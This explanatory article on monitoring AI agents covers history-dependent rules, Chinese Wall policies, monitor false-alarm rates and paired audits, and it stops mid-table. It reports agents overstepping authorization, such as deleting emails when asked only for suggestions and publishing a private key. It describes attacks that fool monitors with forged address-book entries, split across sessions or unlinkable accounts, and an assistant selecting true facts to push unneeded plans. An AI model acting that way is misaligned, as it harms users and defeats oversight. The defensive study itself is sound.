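A developer asks a coding agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an older one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. The agent has permission to copy files and to run Git, the program that uploads projects. But the configuration file contains a private key to an online service, so publishing the project also publishes the key.

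*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4.5 Haiku made this mistake. Nobody had attacked the agent, and the researchers had made it aware of what the file contained.

A per-action check would find no reason to stop either step, since the project needs its configuration file and the developer asked for the project to go on GitHub. Many configuration files hold only harmless settings, such as how much detail a program prints when it crashes, so a ban on publishing them would interfere with ordinary work.

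### Rules that change as the agent works

Adam and colleagues at Brown University built a prototype that applies a new set of rules before every tool call, based on what has happened in the session so far. If the agent has copied a file containing a key, the rules for the next call forbid sending that file over the network. If the file contains only harmless settings, the agent may upload it.

Enforcing such rules requires knowing what each tool really does, and a tool's description may be vague or wrong. The prototype deals with this in three steps:

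1. An analysis program reads the tool's code in advance and lists every kind of effect it could have, such as writing a file or contacting a website.
2. The tool's developer wraps each of these operations in a small sandbox that can check a rule at the moment of use. The analysis program confirms that the developer has not missed any.
3. Before each call, a program on the user's side compares the listed effects with the current rules. It either blocks the call or sends the rules along for the sandboxes to enforce.

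For the upload, the sandbox can cut off the network or hide the configuration file from Git, which then publishes the rest of the project. The team recorded sessions with the agent and replayed them under four kinds of protection:

| Protection | File without a key | File with a key |
|---|---|---|
| None | Published | Published |
| One fixed sandbox | Published | Published |
| Code analysis only | Published | Blocked |
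| Code analysis, sandboxes and changing rules | Published | Blocked |

The fixed sandbox could have stopped the leak only by blocking all network access. Code analysis alone stopped it, but did so by forbidding every shell command once the key had appeared. It also blocked legitimate work in another scenario, where the agent needed to save settings to a particular file.

Three scenarios are enough for a demonstration but too few to measure reliability. The prototype also depends on what Adam and colleagues call an oracle, which supplies the right rules before each call. In practice, someone or something has to recognize that the file contains a secret. That may be easy for a key in a standard format but is harder for a paragraph about an unannounced product.

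Even a correct rule may take effect too late. If the agent breaks a rule on the fifth step, the first four have already happened. Adam and colleagues suggest treating all the steps from one request as a single transaction, so that either all or none take effect. This could work for changes to files, but not for sent emails, which can't be undone. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists irreversible effects and the fallible judgments that some guards rely on among the features of AI agents that are hard to fit into the classical theory of monitors.

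### A leak that one run reveals

Anyone who reads the coding session's log from the start can see the key enter the project folder and the folder go to GitHub. In the scheduling assistant's case, someone can detect the leak only by comparing the offer of slot 11 with another run. The proof that monitors of single runs miss the scheduling leak therefore does not apply to the coding agent.

A suitable rule for a run with actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ is:

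if aᵢ uploads folder f, then no earlier action aⱼ (with j < i) put a secret in f

To enforce this rule, a monitor needs to store only one yes-or-no entry per folder. It should not clear the entry when the agent deletes the secret file, because Git may also upload saved earlier versions. The rule is a narrower version of Schneider's rule against sending after reading, since the agent can still publish other folders.

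Flowsh's labels could serve as this kind of memory, since they would follow the key into the new folder. But Flowsh's default exception for agents that have read only trusted data would probably permit this upload, because the developer's own files are trusted and the leak is an honest mistake.

In the calendar test by Pandey and colleagues, a guard worked better when it remembered earlier actions. Keeping a running total cut the runs in which Qwen3-30B disclosed too much from 22 of 60 to none, while checking each action's purpose left 20. The purpose guard blocked little because each disclosure served the purpose. The running-total guard refuses any action that would exceed the limit, so the zero mainly confirms that it works as designed, as the researchers acknowledge. It raised no false alarms, but with only 60 control runs of each kind, the true rate could be as high as 4.9 percent.

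Gemma-4 stayed within the limit without help. In ten trials of a similar task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did only what the user had authorized, but ten trials cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 26 percent.

Monitoring the coding agent would be harder than what the running-total guard did. The user's consent set a numerical limit, as a privacy budget does, so the guard only had to keep count.

### Chinese walls and split deposits

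Rules that depend on past actions are much older than AI agents. For example, a consultant who has seen one bank's confidential plans should not then see its competitor's. In 1989, Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* turned this into a formal rule for computer systems.

The system groups files by company, and groups competing companies into "conflict of interest" classes. Sandhu explains in *The Chinese Wall Lattice* that a consultant may have information about at most one company in each class. Suppose the system holds files on banks A and B and oil companies X and Y. A new consultant may open any of them. After opening Bank A's file, the consultant can no longer open Bank B's but can still open either oil company's. If the consultant then opens X's, Y's is also off limits. In Young's example in *The Chinese Wall Policy*, a lawyer who advises American Airlines should not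 also advise United, but could advise McDonald's.

A fixed list of permissions cannot express this rule, because a new consultant can open either bank's files at first, but choosing one bank removes access to the other's. The coding agent needs the same kind of rule, under which reading one thing removes permission to do another.

The reading rule has a gap when two people share a file. Suppose Ann has read the files on Bank A and oil company X, and Ben has read those on Bank B and X. If Ann writes something about Bank A in X's file, Ben can read it there, even though both have followed the rule. Brewer and Nash closed this gap by restricting writing. According to Kessler's *On the Chinese Wall Model* (1992), the restriction was so severe that a user could write to only one object, and only early on. Kessler proposed adding new walls as information moves, so that X's file would then conflict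 with Bank B's.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) includes the Chinese Wall in its history of such controls. It argues that research on agents has yet to fully incorporate the later idea of basing permission on an object's history as well as its label. Under that approach, a configuration file that the coding agent copied would stay restricted even under a new name or in a new folder.

American banking law has a similar rule about sequences. Banks must report any cash transaction over $10,000, according to Federal Criminal Defense Advocates' *31 U.S. Code § 5324*. Someone with $27,000 could try to avoid a report by depositing $9,000 a day for three days. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes this illegal if it is done "for the purpose of evading" the requirement. FindLaw's *31 U.S.C. § 5324* gives the maximum sentence as five years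 in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

A shop that takes in $9,000 a day can lawfully make the same three deposits. The legal difference between the two depositors is their purpose. A court can investigate that purpose, but a monitor with access only to the deposits would have to stop both depositors or neither.

### How many harmless runs a monitor stops

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback by checking recorded runs against five general rules. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, turning off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings.

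On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used for FIDES, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o (70.1 percent) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3 percent). On STAC, a set of 483 attacks built from individually harmless steps, they flagged 71.8 percent.

We can learn little about the value of memory from these figures, because the AgentDojo runs contain no approvals. The rules flagged every risky kind of action, and a keyword filter would have given the same results. Kekatos and colleagues consider a false alarm rate of 29.3 percent too high for blocking actions automatically, though the rules could select runs for a person to review.

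A rule about payees gives a better test. Suppose an agent reads its user's inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In a legitimate run, it pays a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In an attack, it makes the same three calls but pays an account number that appears only in an email. The monitor flags a transfer only if the payee has no earlier record:

| Rule for banking tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
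|---|---|---|
| Flag any unapproved transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Flag transfers to payees with no earlier record | 70.0% | 24.0% |

With GPT-4o, the rule that remembers payees cut false alarms from 11 to 6, though in only 25 harmless banking runs, and it missed some attacks that the cruder rule caught. Across all the models in the benchmark, it removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless runs and added none.

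A false alarm rate of 24 percent is still far too high if attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 runs contained a successful attack, the monitor would catch about 7 and interrupt about 2,400 harmless runs. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore compares monitors by how much they catch at a fixed false alarm rate, since operators can tolerate stopping only a small share of legitimate activity.

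Guards based on language models make both kinds of error too. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard that examines each proposed action together with its context. A manual review of the guard's 575 mistakes found 307 false alarms and 268 misses. In 17.5 percent of the misses, the guard failed mainly because it did not connect the steps over which a risk built up.

### Deciding which combinations to forbid

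Nobody can list every harmful combination of tools. AgentDojo has 68 tools, which form 68² = 4,624 ordered pairs and 68³ = 314,432 sequences of three. Even a complete list would not be enough, because copying a file and then publishing it is harmful only if the file contains a secret.

Rules about effects are shorter but incomplete. Kekatos and colleagues' five rules missed 136 of the STAC attacks because those attacks ended in actions outside the five categories, such as changing a spam filter or a calendar.

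Another approach is to list what the task needs and block everything else. In *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a language model writes this list before the agent starts, and it is given only the user's request and the tools' specifications. The list specifies which tools the agent may use, at what stage, how often, and where each value may come from. A fixed program then tracks the agent's progress against the list. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the program allows one payment to the account named on the bill and blocks a second payment or a payment to a different account.

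On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2 percent to zero and lowered the task completion rate by 2.0 percentage points. In a sample of runs, it took 1.63 times as long as an unprotected agent, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL. When the agent needs something that is not on the list, a separate language model decides whether to add it, so the protection depends partly on that model's decisions. The list also has to be specific. If it allowed the coding agent to "publish the project", the agent could still publish the key along with everything else.

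A model can also learn to recognize dangerous combinations without a list. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained an extra component that summarizes the whole run before each action and uses the summary to steer the agent away from harm. Attacks spread over several requests succeeded less than 8 percent of the time, compared with about 20 to 34 percent against the best competing defense. After training with one kind of tool, the component also worked on eight others. But it requires access to the model's internals, and unlike a fixed rule, it cannot guarantee that the agent will avoid a particular combination.

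Users' instructions often leave the limits unclear. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 286 tasks based on documented cases. In one case, a user asks for suggestions about which emails to archive or delete, and the agent deletes some itself. The agent was technically able to delete emails, so only the user's earlier request shows that this was wrong.

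Agents went beyond what the user had authorized in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. The rate was 14.0 percent when the agent had consulted the user before finishing and 21.6 percent when it had not, although this does not prove that consulting caused the difference. The coding agent could have asked, "This folder contains a private key. Should I publish it?", which is much easier to answer than a request to approve a Git command.

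### Memories that an attacker can falsify

A monitor that relies on earlier events gives an attacker a reason to fake them. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by adding one line to the material the agent read, formatted like an address book entry, that named the attacker as a known payee. The monitor then accepted 94 percent of the banking transfers it had previously flagged.

They fixed this by having the monitor trust a payee only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted line then had no effect, and the monitor's other results did not change. An attacker who controlled the address book could still deceive the monitor.

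The monitor also needs a log that records the relevant events. Kekatos and colleagues examined three collections of runs, and none included real timestamps, so nobody could use them to test a rule such as "send the data only if the user consented in the past 24 hours". They recommend recording twelve facts about every action, including the time, the source of the data and any approval.

### Harm spread over sessions and accounts

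Many monitors keep no record of earlier sessions. If the agent copies the key on Monday and publishes the project on Tuesday, such a monitor will allow the upload. Storing a label with the file would solve this problem, but harm can also build up without any single file to label.

Giving a monitor the full history does not necessarily help. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a language model that judged each session separately with one that read the complete log. Both caught about half as many attacks on a set where the harm was visible only across sessions as on an easier set. The log fit comfortably within the amount of text the model could read, so lack of space did not cause the drop. A monitor that kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments did better on both sets. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set and one family of models.

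An attacker may also divide the work among several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups similar requests from different users. When enough mildly suspicious requests collect in one group, a language model examines them together. In tests on simulated traffic, the monitor added almost no delay to about 99 percent of requests.

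With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81.1 to 87.2 percent of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.35 to 3.09 percent of harmless conversations. A monitor that assessed each conversation separately caught 75.0 percent, with a false alarm rate of 2.72 percent. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, pooling evidence across conversations caught 65.8 percent of attacks, compared with 55 percent for separate assessment at the same false alarm rate. Real services probably have an even larger share of harmless traffic.

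Pooling works only if the related requests have something recognizable in common. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that when a service cannot link an attacker's accounts, none of ten defenses stopped decomposition attacks while keeping wrongly blocked requests within set limits. They suggest more reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts, but these would reduce privacy and make access harder for honest users.

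## Adverts and posts that pass review but are shown selectively

In 2019, researchers advertised eleven kinds of job on Facebook and asked the company to show all the ads to the same people. Facebook reviews ads before it runs them, and it accepted all of these. The lumber job ads reached an audience that was about 90 percent men, while the supermarket cashier ads reached one that was 85 percent women.

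A woman who would have wanted a job in lumber work but never saw the ad has reason to complain, though she has no way of knowing that. No secret leaked, no single showing of the ad did any harm, and a man who sees it has nothing to complain about.

### Identical targeting, different audiences

Advertisers on Facebook choose the words, the picture and the group of people who may see an ad. Facebook decides which members of that group see it. Early complaints were about the advertisers' choices. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica showed that they could buy housing ads that excluded people by "ethnic affinity". Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (*Discrimination through optimization*, 2019) tested Facebook's choices instead. They spent over $8,500 on ads whose targeting favored no sex or race.

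For each job, the team ran five versions of the ad, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, or no person. All the ads ran for 24 hours with the same bidding strategy and targeted the same list of about 1.8 million North Carolina voters, half of them white and half Black. Competition from other advertisers affected all the job ads alike, so the differences in who saw them had to come from how Facebook treated the content.

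Facebook tells advertisers the sex of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. The team got around this by listing only white voters from some regions of the state and only Black voters from others, so that the region where an ad appeared revealed the viewer's race. These were some of the most lopsided results:

| Job advertised | Who saw the ads |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
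| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi company | 75% Black |
| Janitor | Over 65% women, over 75% Black |

The audiences for housing ads differed less, ranging from 51 to 72 percent Black depending on the property, with little difference by sex. The team ran each housing ad twice, swapping the regions the second time, in case people in one city wanted cheaper homes.

Facebook may have been responding to early clicks, showing an ad to more men after men had clicked on it. To check, Ali and colleagues made pictures of stereotypically male and female subjects 98 percent transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Men still made up a larger share of the audience for the "male" squares than for the "female" ones, 43 percent compared with 39 percent, and the gap was wider when the ads targeted the whole country. People could not have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook's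 software was probably classifying the pictures and predicting who would be interested.

Budget also affected who saw an ad. The audience for the same ad was over 55 percent men on a very low budget and under 45 percent men on a high one, probably because other advertisers pay more to reach women. An employer with little to spend could therefore reach fewer women than men without knowing it.

The study measured only the team's own ads, so it cannot show how job and housing ads in general reach people. About a tenth of the showings were outside the chosen regions, so the team could not assign a race to those viewers. But the difference between an audience of 90 percent men and one of 85 percent women is far too large to be explained by these limitations. Ali and colleagues concluded that preventing individual advertisers from discriminating in their targeting is not enough to prevent discrimination.

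### A limit on skewed delivery

The US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019, over both its targeting tools and its delivery of ads. That month, Facebook settled a separate lawsuit by agreeing to restrict targeting. Housing advertisers could no longer select people by age, sex or ZIP code, and Facebook revised a tool that finds people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. Researchers later found that the revised tool still produced skewed audiences.

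The government's case ended in June 2022. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) also required Meta to stop using the revised tool for housing ads and to build a Variance Reduction System, which would make the audience that saw a housing ad more closely match the audience eligible to see it.

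Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the system measures this. An impression is one showing of an ad to one user. For each group g, such as women, let

- E(g) be the group's share of all ad impressions, from any advertiser, that eligible users received in the last 30 days
- D(g) be the group's share of this ad's impressions

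The "variance" of the ad is then

½ Σ |E(g) − D(g)|

summed over the groups. This is the total variation distance that limited Xu's monitors, and it gives the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups to match the baseline. If men and women have equal shares of the baseline but men receive 90 percent of an ad's impressions, the variance is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, or 40 percent. To bring it down to 10 percent, Meta would have to reduce the men's share to 60 percent.

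Meta uses the sex that people give in their profiles and estimates their race from their surname and ZIP code. When the measurements show that an ad is missing a group, the system adjusts the ad's bids. Each time Meta can show somebody an ad, it holds an auction, which the ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose an apartment ad has a bid of 100 cents and a quality score of 1. If Meta predicts a 3 percent chance that Ann will click and a 1 percent chance that Bea will, the ad is worth 4 for Ann (100 × 0.03 + 1) and 2 for Bea (100 × 0.01 + 1). If a rival ad is worth 3 for both, Ann sees the apartment ad and Bea sees the rival. Raising the bid for Bea to 250 cents makes the apartment ad worth 3.5 for her, so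 she sees it too. The module that chooses these adjustments receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the ad's audience, but not anyone's sex or race.

### What the outside reviewer checked

The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads that had to stay within a variance of 10 percent and of 5 percent. Meta reported its results every four months to an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta had proposed and was paying, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024, for ads with at least 300 impressions:

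| Requirement | Target share of ads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Race or ethnicity, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Race or ethnicity, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

The targets had risen in stages. Guidehouse had earlier reported that 75.6 percent of ads met the 10 percent limit for race, against a target of 69.7 percent, and then that 80.1 percent did, against a target of 74.0 percent. After the target rose to 80.1 percent, Meta only just met it at first. Guidehouse reported 81.3 percent for the period that began in September 2023.

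Guidehouse calculated figures that matched Meta's exactly, but it worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. It could not examine data on individual users, so it tested Meta's method on artificial data. It found that the results depended somewhat on how Meta sampled users and estimated race, and that Meta's calculations left out some impressions, but judged that none of this was enough to change the verdict. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads and could do little to check whether Meta's totals were right.

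They also found that Meta could meet the targets without giving more people a fair chance to see an ad. The rule counts impressions instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced. The rule also gives every ad equal weight, however many people see it. Because 19 percent of ads may miss the 10 percent limit for race, Meta could choose to exempt the largest ones. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 78.9 percent of all impressions. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta did this, but they note that the targets allow it.

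Their own test compared pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad to turn the system on. They used ads for other things, such as golf and a hair product, because Meta rejects housing ads without the label. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it.

The method partly explains that result. Outsiders cannot see Meta's baseline, so Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that had the system on. Those audiences were bound to be close to their own average. But the system also gave similar audiences to ads for golf and ads for a hair product aimed at Black women, which is good evidence that it works.

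With the system on, the same budget also reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and the cost per person was 12 percent higher. In four of the six tests of the hair product ad, both groups the team compared saw it less often. An apartment ad could meet the fairness target in the same way, while fewer people in every group learned about the apartment. When Imana and colleagues instead divided the advertiser's budget between groups, the ads reached more people in every group at a lower cost than with Meta's system.

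Meta also volunteered to use the system for job and credit ads. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, describes it as applying to any ad that an advertiser places in these categories. But when Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55 to 60 percent Black, close to the 60 to 65 percent it had with no label. Labelled as a housing ad, it reached an audience that was 43 to 44 percent Black. This was one ad, run three times, but it suggests that Meta applied a weaker version to job and credit ads, for which no court required it to meet a target, even though job ads had produced the most striking results in 2019.

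The U.S. Department of Justice announced in January 2023 that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. The agreement does not require Meta to keep the system running or have it checked after that date. The department's case page, as updated in January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer, the last from October 2024 and revised that December.

### What a week of different posts does to people

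The ad studies count who saw which ads, but they don't measure how the ads affected anyone. Researchers can only measure that by changing what people see and studying how they respond.

Facebook ran an experiment of this kind on 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. It left some of the positive posts by friends out of one group's feeds and some of the negative posts out of another's. *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and that people who saw fewer negative posts used slightly fewer negative words.

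The study caused an outcry. Facebook had relied on its general terms of use instead of asking users whether they wanted to take part, and the journal that published the study later issued a statement of concern about this. Critics also objected that counting words is a poor way to measure mood. A user who reads several sad posts may decide it's a bad time to boast about a holiday, without feeling any sadder. The effect was also tiny, at most about a fiftieth of the normal variation between users (a standardized effect of 0.02). Kramer and colleagues replied that even tiny effects add up on a network as large as Facebook.

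Twelve years later, another team that included Hancock asked for consent and measured feelings more directly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, studied 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US election campaign. *Science* published the work in November 2025 under a different title.

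Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension treated posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes as polarizing. After three days without changes, it spent a week pushing these posts far down the feeds of some participants and adding more of them to the feeds of others. Each group had a control group whose feeds the extension left unchanged.

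The team asked participants how warmly they felt toward the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, before the experiment and on the day after it ended. Short surveys in the feed also asked about their emotions as they read. These are the differences from the control groups, with 95 percent confidence intervals for warmth:

| | Fewer polarizing posts | More polarizing posts |
|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment, including controls | 727 | 529 |
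| Exposure to polarizing posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party, a day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while reading, out of 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |

X had allowed all of these posts, and most participants said they noticed no effect on their experience. One of the researchers told Northeastern Global News, "We didn't remove anything," which applies to the group shown fewer polarizing posts. For the other group, the extension added posts from other participants' feeds, chosen to fit the reader's politics.

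Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of rising hostility between the parties. This makes a two-point change easier to picture, but it compares a long national trend with a measurement taken the day after a one-week experiment. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted, and the changes in anger had disappeared by the final survey. The confidence intervals also come close to zero, so the true effects on warmth could be very small. A 23 percent increase in polarizing posts had about as large an effect as a 91 percent decrease, which is somewhat odd, but the estimates are so imprecise that the true effects could differ considerably.

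All the participants supported a party, used X on a computer, and had feeds with at least 5 percent political posts, so the results may not apply to people who see little politics. Earlier experiments had mixed results. During the 2020 election, showing Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order had no detectable effect on polarization, and changing how much they saw from sources that shared their politics had none either. Piccardi and colleagues argue that those changes were too indirect, because they altered the source or order of posts regardless of whether the posts were hostile.

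The experiment did not require X's permission. According to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), realistic tests of a platform's features generally need the platform's cooperation, which researchers rarely get. Ali and colleagues had avoided the same problem by buying ads like any other customer.

### An honest prosecutor with a plan

Some of the posts in the X experiment may have been false or unfair. But selection can change people's decisions even if everything they see is true and they reason perfectly. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

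Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, and so convicts whenever the chance of guilt is at least 50 percent. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. By law, the prosecutor must report the result of any investigation truthfully, but can choose what to investigate, such as which tests to order and which questions to ask an expert.

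Without an investigation, the chance of guilt is 30 percent and the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation leads to 30 convictions. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating result | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Clearing result | 0 | 40 | 40 |

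The judge knows how the investigation works. After an incriminating result, the chance of guilt is 30/60, or 50 percent, so the judge convicts. The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that only 30 percent are guilty.

The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions from a judge who reasons correctly. If the judge convicts c defendants, at least half of them must be guilty, and only 30 defendants are guilty. So c/2 ≤ 30, and c ≤ 60.

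The investigation benefits only the prosecutor and leaves the judge no better or worse off. The judge could give the right verdict in 70 cases by acquitting everyone. With the investigation, the judge correctly convicts 30 defendants and correctly acquits 40, which is the same total.

Limiting how much information the judge received would not have protected the defendants. The judge learns 0.88 bits about each defendant's guilt from the perfect investigation and only 0.28 from the prosecutor's version, yet the prosecutor's version produces twice as many convictions.

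### A sales assistant with approved replies

The phone company's assistant can do the same with two of its approved replies. Suppose 100 customers report a fault. Thirty need to talk to a technician, which requires the Plus plan, and the other 70 can fix the problem for free using the help pages. The assistant can tell who needs a technician by testing the line, but the customers can't. They buy the plan if they think there is at least a 50 percent chance they need it.

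Reply D says that the Plus plan includes support by telephone, and reply C says that the answer may be on the help pages. Both are true whoever receives them. Sales depend on who gets reply D and what the customers believe about how the assistant chooses:

| Who gets reply D | Chance that a recipient needs Plus | Sales if customers know the policy | Sales if customers think D goes only to those who need Plus |
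|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 who need Plus | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| Those 30 and 30 others | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| All 100 | 30% | 0 | 100 |

If customers know the policy, the assistant faces the same limit as the prosecutor. It can sell at most 60 plans, half of them to people who don't need one. If it sends D to everyone, customers learn nothing from the reply and nobody buys. But real customers seldom know how an assistant chooses its replies. If they trust it to recommend the plan only when they need it, it can sell to all 100, including the 70 who could have fixed the fault for free.

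An assistant that can choose from a longer list of facts can mislead customers more convincingly. Suppose the lawyers have approved ten true facts about each of two plans. Eight of the facts about the good plan are favorable, but only three of the facts about the poor plan are. A customer who doesn't know which plan is on offer hears three facts, all favorable. If the assistant picked facts at random, the probability of this would be 56/120 for the good plan and 1/120 for the poor one. A customer who assumed random selection, and began by thinking the two plans equally likely, would now be 98 percent sure that the plan is good. But if the assistant always picks three favorable facts, the customer would hear three favorable facts about either plan, and so should still think the chance is 50 percent.

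Nobody at the company needs to intend any of this. If the company trains the assistant to prefer replies that have led to sales, the assistant may learn to recommend the plan to people who don't need it, and the filter would approve every message. Facebook's software similarly predicted who would click on an ad for lumber jobs.

### Which influence is wrong

One objection is that all selection influences people. A shop has to put something in the window, and an assistant has to mention something first. Even the control groups in the X experiment read posts in an order X had chosen. Showing posts chronologically favors whoever posted last. A company can't eliminate influence the way it can eliminate a leak, so it needs a standard for which influence is wrong.

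Measuring how skewed an ad's audience is does not show whether the skew is objectionable. Ali and colleagues also ran ads for lists of the year's best albums. The audience for the country list was 80 percent white, and the audience for the hip-hop list was 13 percent white. These ads were about as skewed as the job ads, but few people would object, and the researchers acknowledged that Facebook's system might be working as intended. Missing an ad for an album matters much less than missing one for a job or a home, and the law reflects this by forbidding discrimination in housing, employment and credit but not in album recommendations.

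The settlement made housing law measurable for Meta by specifying which groups to compare, what to compare them with and how much difference to allow. All three choices were debatable. For example, because the settlement counted impressions instead of people, a system could meet the targets while reaching fewer people. But Guidehouse could still check whether Meta met the standard, and critics could identify what to correct in it.

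For factual advice, the phone company could judge the assistant by customers' mistakes, comparing what they decide with what they would have decided had they known what the assistant knew. In the example, recommending the plan only to those who need it leads to no unnecessary purchases, the prosecutor's method leads to 30, and recommending it to every trusting customer leads to 70. The company would need to count purchases by people who could have solved their problem for free, and it could use its line tests to identify them.

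Requiring the company to publish how the assistant chooses would stop the assistant from recommending the plan to everyone, because its method works only on customers who don't know about it. But disclosure would not prevent the prosecutor's method, which gets 60 convictions even though the judge knows all about the investigation.

Changes in feeling can't be judged by whether readers end up mistaken, because there is no correct level of warmth toward a political party. A reader who grows colder toward a party after learning of a real scandal has not necessarily been misled. Piccardi and colleagues took their eight attitudes from earlier research that treats them as threats to democracy whichever party they come from. Many people would accept that choice, but the experiment shifted feelings in both directions, and a platform's owner could use the same software to make people angrier.

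Platforms could let people choose what they see rather than decide for everyone. Ebadolahi suggests that platforms ask users which ads for economic opportunities they want to see, instead of relying on predictions of relevance. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, reports that Meta's 2026 settlement of a separate lawsuit over social media addiction requires the company to offer a feed that is not personalized. This lets users avoid posts picked to suit their habits, but it may not make users less hostile, since chronological feeds had no such effect in 2020.

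The phone company has an easier task, because its customers come to get their phones fixed. It can decide in advance that the assistant's choice of reply may depend on the fault and the line test, but not on how frightened a customer sounds. A paired audit, with customers alike in everything but tone, could check this. An assistant that recommended the Plus plan to everyone would pass that audit, so the company would also have to count how many customers bought a plan they didn't need.

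## Testing and limiting what an assistant's choices depend on

The phone company can check whether its assistant pushes the Plus plan on frightened customers by writing pairs of messages that report the same fault and differ only in tone. If the frightened versions get reply D more often, the assistant is using tone, which it should ignore. In a paired audit, the auditor holds fixed everything that is allowed to influence the choice, varies one thing that isn't, and compares what the agent does. This gives the auditor a second run to compare with the first. Pandey and colleagues proved that without a second run, a monitor has to accept false alarms or miss the dependence.

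### Job applications that differ only in the name

Researchers developed the method to study discrimination by people. Employers know things about applicants that surveys don't record, so a hiring gap between two groups might reflect differences that researchers can't see. Some researchers therefore sent matched pairs of actors to job interviews, but no two people are exactly alike, and the actors knew what the study was about. Sending written applications instead avoids both problems.

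For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave each CV either a name common among White Americans, such as Emily Walsh, or one common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with White names and 6.45 percent of those with Black names. A White name raised the chance of a callback as much as eight extra years of experience did.

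An employer would have noticed two identical CVs, so the study sent four different ones to most ads, and the comparison is valid only on average. It measured callbacks rather than job offers, and some employers may not have noticed the names.

A language model that handles each request separately has no memory of the last applicant, so an auditor can show it the same CV twice. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 models. They wrote 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles for about 6,000 real job postings, with a White name on one profile in each pair and a Black name on the other. The models answered "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. These are five of the results:

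| Model | Released | Gap in favor of White names (percentage points) | "Yes" to the White name only | "Yes" to the Black name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | 381 | 527 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
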